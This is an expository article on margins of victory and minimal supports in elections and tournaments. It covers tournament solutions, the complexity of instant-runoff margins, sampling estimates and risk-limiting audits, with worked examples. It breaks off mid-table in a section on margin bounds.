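# Margin of victory and minimal supports: how secure an election winner is, and why it won

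## Elections, tournaments and who counts as a winner

An election applies a rule to a set of votes and returns a winner, or sometimes several. The margin of victory is the smallest change to the data that would make a winner lose, so it measures how secure the win is. A minimal support explains what guarantees the win. It is a set of results that secures the win whatever the other results are, and removing any result from the set would break that guarantee.

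Both ideas come from computational social choice, the field that uses mathematics and computer science to study collective decisions. They apply equally to sports leagues in which every team plays every other team.

### From ballots to pairwise comparisons

Suppose n voters each rank m candidates from best to worst, without ties. Candidate x beats candidate y if more than half of the voters rank x above y. Much of the theory assumes that n is odd, which rules out ties between two candidates.

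Take three voters and six candidates, with these ballots (best candidate on the left):

- c, f, d, b, e, a
- e, d, c, f, b, a
- f, b, e, d, c, a

f is above e on the top and bottom ballots, so f beats e by two votes to one. Counting all fifteen pairs this way gives example T: f beats a, b, d and e; e beats a, c and d; d beats a, b and c; c beats a, b and f; b beats a and e; and a beats nobody. The example comes from *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions*, by Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, which presents it directly as pairwise results. The three ballots are one way to produce those results.

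A record that gives the winner of every pair is called a tournament. A candidate who beats every other candidate is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed electing such a candidate. T has no Condorcet winner, because even f, who wins four out of five comparisons, loses to c.

The reason is a majority cycle in which f beats e, e beats c, and c beats f. With the other candidates removed, the three ballots read c-f-e, e-c-f and f-e-c, so each of these wins is by two votes to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Because this can happen, voting theory needs more than the rule of electing whoever beats everyone.

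For any tournament, there is a set of ballots that produces it. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein give McGarvey's short 1953 proof in *Tournament Solutions*. For each pair in which x should beat y, the proof adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order; the other ranks the rest in the reverse order, then x, then y. The two ballots cancel on every pair except x and y, where both favour x. With m candidates, at most m(m − 1) voters are therefore needed.

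Unlike a tournament, a weighted tournament records the size of each victory, by giving the number of the n voters who prefer each candidate in a pair to the other. The difference between the two numbers is the pair's majority margin. Some authors call this difference a margin of victory, but in the literature on tournaments that term means the change needed to unseat a winner. Majority margins are all odd when n is odd and all even when n is even. *Choosing from a weighted tournament* (De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon, 2000) describes a 1987 theorem of Debord that this is the only restriction on them: any table of majority margins that are all odd, or all even, comes from some set of ballots, though it may take more than n voters to produce it.

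The winner under some rules cannot be determined from either record. Plurality voting, for example, depends on who is ranked first on each ballot, which pairwise counts do not show.

### Rules that use only who beats whom

A tournament solution is a rule that selects a nonempty set of winners from a tournament or weighted tournament. The simplest is the Copeland rule. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of candidates they beat, and the candidates with the highest score win. In T, f wins with a score of four.

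The top cycle is the smallest nonempty group of candidates each of whom beats everyone outside the group. Equivalently, it consists of the candidates who reach everyone else, where x reaches y if a chain of wins leads from x to y, meaning that x beats someone, who beats someone else, and so on down to y. In T, the top cycle contains everyone but a. Candidate b, for instance, directly beats only a and e, but it reaches the others because e beats c and d, and c beats f.

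The uncovered set is stricter, and b's indirect path is not enough to win under it. One candidate covers another if the first beats the second and everyone the second beats. In T, f covers b because f beats b and both candidates b beats, a and e. The uncovered set contains the candidates nobody covers, which in T are c, d, e and f.

The winners under this rule can also be described by paths, as the candidates who reach every other candidate in at most two steps. To see why, suppose that x does not cover y. Then either y beats x, which is a path of one step, or y beats some third candidate whom x does not beat. That third candidate beats x, so y reaches x in two steps. Candidate b is not a winner because its shortest path to f, through e and c, takes three steps.

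| Candidate | Beats | Copeland score | Steps needed to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | a, b, d, e | 4 | 2 |
| e | a, c, d | 3 | 2 |
| d | a, b, c | 3 | 2 |
| c | a, b, f | 3 | 2 |
| b | a, e | 2 | 3 |
| a | nobody | 0 | impossible |

The k-kings are the candidates who reach everyone in at most k steps, where k is at least three. They form a set between the uncovered set and the top cycle. Setting k = 2 would give the uncovered set, and k = m − 1 gives the top cycle, since no shortest path has more than m − 1 steps. In T, the 3-kings are already b, c, d, e and f.

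The Banks set is defined using chains, which are groups of candidates whose results against one another contain no cycle, so they can be ordered from strongest to weakest. A candidate belongs to the Banks set if he or she heads a chain and no candidate outside it beats all its members. In T, d heads the chain d, c, b. Only e and f beat d, but e loses to b and f loses to c, so d is a Banks winner. Candidate b is not a Banks winner, because a chain headed by b can include only a and e below b, and f beats a, b and e. The full Banks set of T is c, d, e and f.

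Here it is the same as the uncovered set, but in general it can be smaller. According to Brill and colleagues, the Copeland winners and the Banks set both lie inside the uncovered set, which lies inside the set of k-kings, which lies inside the top cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, all of these rules select only that candidate.

### Rules that use the vote counts

Example W, from *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025), is for rules that depend on the size of each victory. It has five voters and four candidates, and the ballots a-d-b-c, c-a-d-b, b-a-d-c, b-c-a-d and a-c-b-d produce it. Each cell below gives the number of voters who prefer the row candidate to the column candidate.

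| | a | b | c | d | Borda score | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| b | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 | 0 |

A candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across all pairwise comparisons, so a scores 3 + 3 + 5 = 11. The usual Borda method gives the same totals by having each ballot award m − 1 points to its first candidate, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. A candidate's maximin score is the fewest votes it receives against any opponent, which for a is 3, against both b and c. Under both rules the highest score wins, and in W both select a.

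Candidate a also beats everyone in W and is therefore the Condorcet winner. The maximin rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, since only such a candidate can win more than half the votes in every comparison. The Borda rule may elect someone else. Suppose three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x. Then x beats both rivals by three votes to two, which gives x a Borda score of six. But y gets two votes against x and all five against z, so y wins with a score of seven.

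The weighted uncovered set extends the idea of covering to vote counts. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) says that x weighted-covers y if x beats y and wins at least as many votes as y against each of the other candidates. The winners are the candidates that no other candidate weighted-covers. In W, a weighted-covers b because a beats b, both win three votes against c, and a wins five votes against d while b wins three. Candidate a also weighted-covers c and d, so a is the only winner.

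A candidate x is in the weighted uncovered set if, for every other candidate y, x at least ties with y or wins more votes against some third candidate z than y does. The corresponding paths again have at most two steps.

Weighted covering is harder to achieve than ordinary covering, because x must win at least as many votes as y against every third candidate, not merely beat every candidate that y beats. The weighted uncovered set therefore contains the whole uncovered set. De Donder and colleagues show that it also contains all the Borda winners, because a candidate who weighted-covers another always has the higher Borda score.

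*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a voting rule of the same name for handling majority cycles. The rule marks the win or wins with the smallest majority margin in each cycle, then discards all the marked wins after going through every cycle. Each remaining win counts as a defeat, and the undefeated candidates are the winners.

In Holliday and Pacuit's three-candidate example, a beats b by 1,000 votes, b beats c by 2,000, and c beats a by 3,000. Split Cycle discards the weakest win in this cycle, which is a's win over b. Candidate a is still defeated by c, and c by b, so b wins. They prove that at least one candidate always remains undefeated. W has no cycles, so every win in W counts as a defeat, and a is the only Split Cycle winner there.

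The number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of candidates, so the procedure is impractical to compute for large elections. A version that uses paths avoids this problem. The strength of a path is the smallest majority margin along it. A win of y over x counts as a defeat exactly when its majority margin is greater than the strength of every path from x back to y. In the example, a beats b by 1,000 votes, but the path from b through c to a has strength 2,000, so a's win over b does not count as a defeat.

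### When a computation is feasible

Differences of this kind matter for margins and minimal supports as well as for winners. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

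Copeland winners are easy to find by counting wins, but the Slater rule is NP-hard to compute. It elects the top candidate in the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Brandt and colleagues report that the problem remains NP-hard even with only thirteen voters.

### How far the rules narrow the field

In T the uncovered set keeps four of the six candidates and the top cycle keeps five. In large tournaments, these sets often exclude few candidates or none. Fey proved in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that, if a fair coin decides each pair, the probability that the Banks set contains every candidate tends to one as the number of candidates grows. The same is true of the uncovered set and the top cycle, because they contain the Banks set.

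A rough calculation shows why this happens for the uncovered set. Suppose that y beats x. Any third candidate provides a two-step path from x to y with probability one quarter, so the probability that none of the m − 2 other candidates does is (3/4)^(m−2). This probability shrinks much faster than the number of pairs grows. With fifty candidates, the chance that the uncovered set leaves anybody out is below one in 800.

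Coin flips are a poor model of elections because some candidates are plainly stronger than others. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, therefore let the probabilities differ between pairs, provided that each candidate has a probability of at least p of beating each other candidate and that the results of different pairs are independent. The top cycle still contains every candidate with high probability, even if p shrinks as m grows, so long as p shrinks more slowly than 1/m. The corresponding threshold for the uncovered set is √(log m / m).

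This model's main weakness for describing voting is that it assumes the results of different pairs are independent, when they come from the same ballots. Saile and Suksompong cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which most rules eliminated considerably more candidates when the tournaments came from realistic models of voters' preferences.

More recent experiments also point to large winner sets in tournaments of moderate size, at least for the top cycle. *Maps of Tournaments* (Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa, 2026) examined 368 tournaments with twelve players. Of these, 148 came from American professional basketball and Polish league bridge, and most of the others came from random models. The top cycle contained all twelve players in 268 tournaments and a single player in only 46, while the Copeland rule had a single winner in 224.

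Copeland is the exception among these rules. *On Round-Robin Tournaments with a Unique Maximum Score* (2022) proves that, in the coin-flip model, the probability of a single highest score tends to one. But Fey warns against reading much into such a victory, because in a large random tournament the winner's score is almost always close to that of some losing candidate. A rule can thus elect nearly all the candidates, or choose among them by a difference too small to mean much. Brill and colleagues give the size of the winner sets as their reason for attaching a margin to each candidate.

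## How many ballots would have to change to change the winner

The margin of victory of an election is the smallest number of ballots that must be altered to change the winner. Each altered ballot may become any other ranking, but the total number of ballots stays the same. The margin does not show how many different ways of altering the ballots would change the winner, though other measures do. For tournaments, the margin is defined by changes to pairwise results instead of ballots.

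Under plurality voting, the margin is half the gap between the top two candidates, rounded up, because each ballot that moves from the winner to the runner-up closes the gap by two. *Complexity of Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Rivest, Shen and Xia, 2011) gives an example in which ten voters rank A-B-C, fifteen rank B-A-C and four rank C-A-B. B leads A by five first places, so the plurality margin is three.

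Under instant-runoff voting, the same ballots have a margin of one. This rule removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it, and repeats until one candidate is left. Here C is eliminated and its four ballots go to A, which leaves B ahead by 15 to 14. If one voter switched from B to A, A would win.

In that election the last round shows how close the result was, but it can also mislead. Suppose that 40 voters rank A-B-C, 31 rank B-A-C and 29 rank C-B-A. Candidate C drops out first and B wins the last round by 60 to 40. Half of that gap, rounded up, is the last-round margin, which is ten. Yet two changed ballots are enough to unseat B:

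| | First round | Last round | First round, two ballots changed | Last round, two ballots changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 69 |
| B | 31 | 60 | 29 | – |
| C | 29 | – | 31 | 31 |

If two of B's voters put C first instead, B comes last and drops out. B's remaining 29 ballots then go to A, so A gains from two voters moving towards C.

Changing one ballot would leave B and C tied at 30. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2015) assumes that an adversary may choose who drops out in a tie, so the margin here is one. If B must be strictly last to drop out, the margin is two. Letting an adversary break ties can slightly understate a margin but never overstate it.

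A real example is the 2011 election for the Australian seat of Balmain, in New South Wales. With three candidates left, the Liberals had 15,293 votes, the Greens 14,584 and Labor 13,809. Labor was eliminated, and far more of its votes went to the Greens than to the Liberals. The Greens won by 2,477 votes, so the last-round margin was 1,239. But the Greens had led Labor by only 775 votes in the previous round, so the true margin was at most 388.

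This matters because many jurisdictions use the last-round margin to decide whether to hold an automatic recount. They will miss some close elections as a result, and an attacker could exploit the rule. *Election Manipulation 100* examines attacks that change the winner and give the new winner a last-round margin of at least 100, enough to avoid a recount. An attacker can always do this by changing the fewest ballots needed to alter the result, then 100 more in the new winner's favour. In a small number of the seats examined, fewer changes would be enough.

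### Which rules make the margin easy to compute

*Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) shows how hard the margin is to compute under the main voting rules. For rules with a single winner, deciding whether the margin is at most k is the same problem as deciding whether a briber who can rewrite k ballots can unseat that winner. Researchers who study bribery see this hardness as a protection, but it is an obstacle for anyone checking an election.

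The Borda margin is easy to compute. To help a given rival most, a changed ballot should rank the rival first and the winner last. The gain then depends only on how many more points the old ballot gave the winner than the rival. An algorithm can sort the ballots by that difference, largest first, and change them in order until the rival catches up. It repeats this for every rival, and the smallest number of changes needed is the margin. In example W, a leads b by 11 points to 8. Changing the ballot a-d-b-c to b-c-d-a takes three points from a and gives two to b, so b wins by 10 to 8 and the margin is one.

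The same method works for every rule that awards fixed points for each position on a ballot, including plurality. Xia also gives polynomial-time algorithms for approval voting, in which voters approve any number of candidates, for plurality with a runoff between the top two, and for the Bucklin rule. Under Bucklin, a candidate's score is the smallest number k for which more than half of the ballots rank that candidate in the top k, and the candidate with the lowest score wins.

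| Rule | Exact margin | Approximation in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules, approval, Bucklin, plurality with runoff | polynomial time | unnecessary |
| Maximin | NP-hard | within a factor of 2 |
| Copeland | NP-hard | within a factor of order log m |
| Instant runoff, ranked pairs | NP-hard even to tell whether it is one | none below a factor of 2, unless P = NP |

Maximin is harder than Borda because a rival may need to gain votes against several opponents at once, and no single number measures how useful a ballot is. In Xia's proof, a rival c loses to each of q other candidates by the same amount, and q/3 ballots may change. Each useful ballot already ranks c above three of the q candidates, so moving c to the top gains a vote against all of them except those three. To catch up with the winner, c must miss a gain against each candidate at most once. The triples on the changed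 ballots therefore cannot overlap, and finding such triples in a given collection is a known NP-complete problem.

A good approximation is nevertheless simple. Let g be the gap between the two highest maximin scores. One changed ballot moves each score by at most one vote, so it closes the gap by at most two, and the margin is at least g/2. It is always enough to change g ballots that rank the winner above the opponent it does worst against, putting the runner-up first and the winner last. This lowers the winner's score by at least g and does not lower the runner-up's. For Copeland, the corresponding argument has to reverse several comparisons together. Some ballot always helps with at least half of the comparisons still outstanding, and this repeated halving produces the factor of log m.

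Both problems are also tractable when the margin is small. For a fixed k, an algorithm can try every group of k ballots, and the number of steps grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of ballots.

No such shortcut exists for instant-runoff voting, where it is NP-complete to decide whether changing a single ballot can change the winner. Xia's proof starts from Bartholdi and Orlin's result that it is NP-complete to decide whether one more voter, who knows the other n − 1 ballots, can get a favourite candidate c elected. Xia inserts a new candidate d just below c on each of those ballots, then adds n ballots with d first, which gives d a majority. If one of d's voters switches to a ballot that would have elected c in the original problem, with d added at the bottom, the other candidates drop out in the same order as before and c beats d in the last round by n votes to n − 1. The margin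 is one exactly when such a ballot exists.

Any polynomial-time approximation that was always within a factor of less than two could distinguish a margin of one from a margin of two, so it would also solve this problem. The same holds for ranked pairs, a rule that accepts pairwise wins from the largest majority margin to the smallest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted.

### How large margins tend to be

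Xia also proved a theorem about the typical size of the margin when every voter draws a ranking independently from the same probability distribution, in which every ranking has some chance of appearing. If the number of candidates stays fixed as n grows, then for every rule in the table the margin is, with high probability, either of order √n or at least some fixed fraction of n.

If each of a million voters is equally likely to choose either of two candidates, the margin comes only from random variation and is typically a few hundred ballots. If each voter instead chooses the first candidate with probability 52 percent, the expected lead is 40,000 votes and the margin is close to 20,000 ballots. Doubling the number of voters would increase the typical margin by only about 40 percent in the first case, but would double it in the second.

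Xia can extend this to other rules because each can be computed by turning every ballot into a list of numbers, adding up the lists, and picking the winner from the order of the totals alone. For Copeland, the totals can be the votes in each pairwise comparison. If two totals have different expected values, the difference between them grows in proportion to n, and so does the number of ballots needed to reverse their order. If their expected values are equal, the difference is only of order √n. The margin is therefore of order √n if different ways of breaking these expected ties can produce different winners, and of order n if they all produce the same winner.

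Whether a tie matters depends on the voting rule. In a variant of the earlier example, A-B-C has a probability of about 40 percent and B-A-C and C-B-A have about 30 percent each, with the tiny remainder spread over the other rankings so that B and C stay tied. Under plurality, the tie for second place doesn't matter, and the margin is about 5 percent of n because A leads by ten points. Under instant-runoff voting, the same tie determines whether B or C is eliminated, and therefore whether A or B wins, so the margin is of order √n.

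Large margins are the rule in this model because an exact tie in the probabilities is a special case. However, the theorem gives no lower limit on the margin as a fraction of n. If one of two candidates has a probability of 50.1 percent, the expected margin is a thousand ballots in a million. Real voters also influence one another and respond to the same events, so their ballots are not independent draws.

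### Searching through the orders of elimination

The instant-runoff margin is NP-hard to compute, and every known exact method may take exponential time on some elections, but real elections have turned out to be much easier. In *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*, Magrino, Rivest, Shen and colleagues (2011) devised a method that searches through the possible orders of elimination that end with a different winner.

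For any one elimination order, a linear program finds the fewest ballots that must change to produce it. A linear program minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. This one groups ballots that would count for the same candidate in every round. Its variables are the numbers of ballots that move into and out of each group, and its inequalities require the candidate eliminated in each round to have no more votes than any other remaining candidate.

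Trying every order is impractical with many candidates, since eighteen candidates have more than six quadrillion orders. Magrino and colleagues therefore use branch and bound, building the orders backwards from the new winner. For a partial order such as "C second, A first", they delete all the other candidates from the ballots and solve the linear program for the smaller election. The answer is a lower bound for every full order with that ending. If this bound is at least as large as the smallest margin found so far, the method discards all those orders.

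In the example with 40, 31 and 29 ballots, the search starts with the last-round margin of ten as its upper bound. If A wins and B comes second, A must beat B in the last round, which takes ten changes and doesn't improve the bound. If A wins and C comes second, the lower bound is zero because A already beats C by 71 to 29, so the search continues. In the only full order with this ending, B drops out first. That takes one change, with the tie going against B, so the upper bound falls to one. The search discards the orders in which C wins because they need at least 21 changes, since C loses to both A and B by 71 to 29.

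Blom and colleagues sped up the search with a second lower bound, which uses the candidates missing from a partial order. All of them must drop out before the candidates in it. Suppose that e must drop out before c. Candidate e always has at least its f(e) first places. When e drops out, c can have at most the Δ ballots that rank c above e and above every other candidate in the partial order, so at least (f(e) − Δ)/2 ballots must change. In the example, C can win only if A drops out before C, but A has 40 first places and C is above A on only 29 ballots, so at least six ballots must change. Once the search has found a margin of one, it can therefore rule out, without solving a linear program, every order in which C wins.

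Blom and colleagues tested both methods on 29 American elections held between 2007 and 2014. The original method had already solved 24 of 25 elections from 2007 to 2010, but it could not solve the 2007 San Francisco mayoral election within twelve hours. The improved method took less than two seconds on each of those 25. The table gives its results for six of the 29.

| Election | Candidates | Ballots | Last-round margin | Margin of victory | Seconds |
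|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 162 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 3,650 | 1,111 | 0.01 |
| Oakland city council, district 3, 2012 | 7 | 26,761 | 684 | 386 | 0.01 |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 122,268 | 1,013 | 1,013 | 0.02 |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | 50,837 | 50,837 | 1.3 |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | 6,949 | 6,949 | 1.2 |

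The last-round margin was wrong in only three of the 29 elections, the first three in the table, but in Aspen it was more than four times too large. The number of candidates is a poor predictor of how hard the true margin is to compute. Minneapolis, with 36 candidates, required two linear programs, while Aspen, with eleven, required 224.

Instead of searching for the exact margin, one can compute bounds on it in polynomial time. Cary (2011), in *Estimating the Margin of Victory for Instant-Runoff Voting*, proposed several, including an upper bound that finds the fewest ballot changes needed to eliminate the winner in each round and takes the smallest of these numbers. In the example, eliminating the winner takes one ballot change in the first round or ten in the second, so the bound is one, which is the exact margin. Blom and colleagues report that another set of lower bounds, by Sarwate,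 Checkoway and Shacham, equalled the exact margin in 18 of 31 elections.

Some disputes concern missing or surplus ballots instead of altered ones. The branch-and-bound method can also compute the fewest ballots that would have to be added, or removed, to change the winner. In Aspen both figures are 70, twice the ordinary margin, because adding or removing a ballot usually closes a gap by one vote instead of two. Losing 50 ballots there could not have changed the result. Such a calculation might have helped in Western Australia, where officials lost 1,375 ballots from the 2013 Senate election and the state had to vote again in 2014.

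*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) uses margins in single seats to assess how many votes would have to change to alter the outcome for a whole parliament. The Senate election, however, filled six seats at once by the single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant-runoff voting. Candidates who reach a quota win a seat and pass on their surplus votes at a reduced value, so linear programs are no longer enough. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) describes an exact method from 2019 that searches over who wins a seat or drops out in each round and solves non-linear programs as it does so. The 2025 paper itself concentrates on lower bounds.

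### Estimating the margin from a sample

All of these methods need every ballot, but a pollster has only a sample. Dey and Narahari's *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2018) shows how to estimate the margin from ballots drawn at random. If the true margin is M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by at most cM + εn ballots. The εn term is unavoidable because a small sample cannot distinguish a margin of one ballot from a margin of ten.

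For plurality voting they achieve c = 0 with a sample of

(12/ε²) ln(2/δ)

ballots. An estimate within 10 percent of the electorate, with 99 percent confidence, therefore takes about 6,360 ballots, however many people voted. Precision is expensive, though. An error of 1 percent takes a hundred times as many, or about 636,000 ballots. Dey and Narahari also prove that no method can avoid this growth in proportion to 1/ε², so sampling can identify a landslide but is of little use for measuring a very close result.

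For other scoring rules, the formula becomes (12/ε²) ln(2m/δ) and c is one third. Assume that a last place earns no points, and let g be the gap between the top two scores divided by the points for a first place. Changing one ballot can narrow the gap by at most twice the points for a first place, by moving the winner from top to bottom and the runner-up from bottom to top. Changing a well-chosen ballot narrows the gap by at least the points for one first place. The margin therefore lies between g/2 and roughly g, so an estimate of 2g/3 is wrong by at most about a third of the margin.

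For maximin, a sample twice as large gives the same accuracy, even though computing the exact margin is NP-hard. Xia's hardness proof depends on distinguishing a margin of q/3 ballots from a margin of one more, and that difference doesn't matter when an error of εn ballots is allowed. The gap between the top two maximin scores determines the margin to within a factor of two. A random sample estimates that gap well because the gap depends only on the share of voters on each side of each pairwise comparison.

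The guarantee for Copeland is much weaker because c approaches one as the number of candidates grows, so the permitted error becomes almost as large as the margin. Dey and Narahari give no estimate for instant-runoff voting or ranked pairs, for which no comparable gap is known.

### How the margin determines the size of an audit

Knowing the margin helps in checking election results. Voting machines and scanners can misread ballots, and officials can check the machines' readings against the paper ballots. *Risk-limiting Audits and the Margin of Victory in Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) describes a risk-limiting audit as one that has less than a chosen probability α of certifying the result if the reported winner is wrong. The auditors draw ballots at random and compare each one with its electronic record. They continue until the evidence for the reported winner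 is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

The margin enters through a short calculation. If the reported winner is wrong, at least M of the n records must differ from the paper, since fewer differences could not have changed the winner. A random ballot therefore reveals an error with probability at least M/n. The chance that K random ballots reveal none is at most (1 − M/n)^K, which falls below α once K reaches about

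(n/M) ln(1/α).

With a risk limit of 5 percent, an audit that finds no errors can stop after roughly 3n/M ballots, where n is the number of ballots cast and M is the smallest number that would have to change to change the winner. That is nine ballots for the San Francisco mayoral election of 2007 and 218 for the Aspen council election. Auditors in Aspen who relied on the last-round margin of 162 would have stopped after 48 ballots, with about an even chance of missing a wrong result instead of a one-in-twenty chance.

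The formula gives a minimum sample size, because it assumes that the sample contains no errors. Sarwate and colleagues note that almost every election has some miscounted ballots, so in practice auditors must allow for harmless errors and take larger samples when they find them. Auditors can also use a lower bound instead of the exact margin. If the bound is below the true margin, they check more ballots than necessary, but the risk limit still holds. If they use an upper bound, such as the last-round margin, they may check too few ballots to meet the risk limit.

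Comparing each sampled ballot with its record also greatly reduces the number of ballots an audit must examine. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, studied how many ballots are needed to identify the winner from the sample alone when the margin is at least a fraction ε of the votes. For plurality, this number grows in proportion to 1/ε², whereas in a comparison audit it grows in proportion to 1/ε. With a margin of 1 percent, a comparison audit needs about 300 ballots if it finds no errors, while a method that uses only the votes in the sample needs some multiple of 10,000.

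Checks designed for plurality elections may not work under instant-runoff voting. Sarwate and colleagues describe the hand count that San Francisco used at the time. Officials counted the first, second and third choices in randomly chosen precincts and compared them with the machine totals. They also ran a separate instant-runoff count within each precinct. A city task force constructed two sets of ballots that would look identical under this procedure but elect different winners, so a perfect match would not confirm the result.

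San Francisco later tried a risk-limiting audit on its 2019 election for district attorney. *You can do RLAs for IRV* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports that a sample of 200 ballots was enough to confirm the outcome among the postal votes at well under a 5 percent risk.

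## How close one candidate is to entering or leaving the winner set

When a rule elects several candidates, a single margin for the whole election does not distinguish between them. In example T, where the uncovered set contains c, d, e and f, it does not show which of the four is most secure, or whether a or b came closer to joining them. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) therefore gives every candidate its own margin, including the losers.

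Their definition uses reversal sets. A destructive reversal set for a winner is a set of pairwise results whose reversal removes that candidate from the winner set. A constructive reversal set for a non-winner is a set whose reversal brings that candidate in. Each pairwise result has a positive cost, and the cost of a set is the sum of the costs of its members. The margin of victory of a candidate x is then

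- the cost of the cheapest destructive reversal set for x, if x is a winner;
- minus the cost of the cheapest constructive reversal set for x, if x is not.

In the simplest version, each reversed result counts as 1, so the size of the margin is the fewest reversals needed to change whether the candidate wins. The margin is positive for winners and negative for everyone else. A constructive reversal set always exists under the rules for unweighted tournaments described earlier, because reversing all of a candidate's defeats makes it a Condorcet winner.

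This margin counts results between pairs of candidates, whereas the margin of an election counts ballots. Pairwise results are a more natural unit in a sports league, where each result is a separate match, than in an election, where every ballot contributes to every pairwise result.

### The margins in example T

In T, f beats a, b, d and e; e beats a, c and d; d beats a, b and c; c beats a, b and f; b beats a and e; and a beats nobody. When every reversal counts as 1, the margins are as follows.

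| Candidate | Uncovered set, Banks set | Copeland | Top cycle, 3-kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| c, d, e | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| a | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Every 1 outside the Copeland column comes from reversing the same result. Candidate f loses only to c, so reversing that loss makes f a Condorcet winner and removes all the other winners from the winner set.

Removing f from the winner set takes two reversals under all four rules. f has at least two separate routes of one or two steps to every other candidate. For instance, it reaches c through d and through e, and it reaches e directly and through b. One reversal can break only one of the routes to a given candidate, so f stays in the uncovered set, and therefore among the 3-kings and in the top cycle. Checking each possible reversal shows that f also stays in the Banks set. Two reversals are enough because e loses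 only to b and f, and reversing both defeats makes e a Condorcet winner.

Candidate b is outside the uncovered set because it cannot reach f within two steps. Reversing f's win over b would fix that. Reversing f's win over e would also work without changing any of b's own results, because b already beats e and would then reach f through e. Similarly, a football team can qualify because of a match between two of its rivals.

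Candidate a has no wins, so it must gain at least one. One win is not enough for the uncovered set, because a would then have to reach everyone else through the candidate it beat, and no candidate in T beats all the others. Wins over d and f are enough, because f beats b and e, and d beats c. The top cycle allows longer routes, so a win over f alone brings a in.

Under Copeland, f has four wins and c, d and e have three each. Reversing f's win over e leaves e with four wins and f with three, so f's margin is 1. Each of c, d and e has a margin of −1, because turning one defeat into a win lets it tie with f or overtake it. Candidate b has only two wins, but its margin is also −1, because reversing its defeat by f leaves five candidates tied on three wins. The fifteen results in T give an average of 2.5 wins per candidate, so a Copeland winner must have at least three. Candidate a has no wins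 and therefore needs three reversals, and wins over f and any two others are enough.

A sole winner can be easy to unseat. Copeland elects only f, but one reversal can remove it. The uncovered set elects f and three others, and no single reversal removes f, though one can remove all three of the others.

### Counting votes instead of results

The costs in the definition can reflect how decisive each result was. In the three ballots behind T, a loses to everyone 3–0, f beats b 3–0, and every other result is 2–1. Reversing a 3–0 result takes two votes and reversing a 2–1 result takes one. If those are the costs, the lowest-cost way to bring b into the uncovered set is to make f lose to e, at a cost of 1, since reversing b's own loss to f now costs 2.

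The change for a is greater. For a to beat both d and f now takes four votes. Three votes are enough if a beats f, which takes two, and f beats c, which takes one. Candidate f then beats all the remaining candidates, so a reaches everyone through f, and a's margin is −3.

These weights still apply to reversing whole pairwise results, which is enough for rules that use only who beats whom. Borda and other rules that use the vote counts can change their winner even if no pairwise result reverses. Döring and Peters therefore let votes move within a pair. Each pair has n votes in total, so each vote x loses against y is one that y gains against x. A winner's margin is the smallest total number of votes that must move to remove it from the winner set, and a non-winner's is minus the smallest total that must move to bring it in. With n = 1, this is the same as counting reversed results.

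In example W, which has five voters, a has a Borda score of 11 and b has 8. Moving one vote from a to b in their own comparison makes the scores 10 and 9, and moving a second makes them 9 and 10. One vote is not enough to close the three-point gap, because it changes the difference between two candidates by at most two points. Candidates c and d would need more votes moved to overtake a, so a's Borda margin is 2. Similar calculations give the other margins in W.

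| Candidate | Borda | Weighted uncovered set | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| b | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| c | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| d | −4 | −2 | −3 |

Candidate a is most secure in the weighted uncovered set, because a rival has to beat a and also do at least as well as a against every other opponent. The closest rival is b, which needs one more vote to beat a and two more against d, where a has five votes and b has three. Under Split Cycle, one vote is enough to unseat a. It gives b a 3–2 win over a, which counts as a defeat because no path of wins leads back from a to b.

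Under Split Cycle, candidate d needs three votes, all against a. They turn d's 5–0 loss to a into a 3–2 win, which creates two cycles. In one, d beats a, a beats b, and b beats d. In the other, c takes the place of b. All the wins in these cycles have the same majority margin, so the rule discards them, including the wins of b and c over d. Under Borda, d needs four votes. It starts with four points and needs at least eight to win, because the 30 points in W average 7.5 per candidate.

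### How large the margins can be

A margin of 2 means more in a tournament with six candidates than in one with sixty, so it helps to know how large a margin can get. Brill and colleagues prove these limits for m candidates when every reversal counts as 1.

| Rule | Most reversals needed to remove a winner | Most reversals needed to bring in a non-winner |
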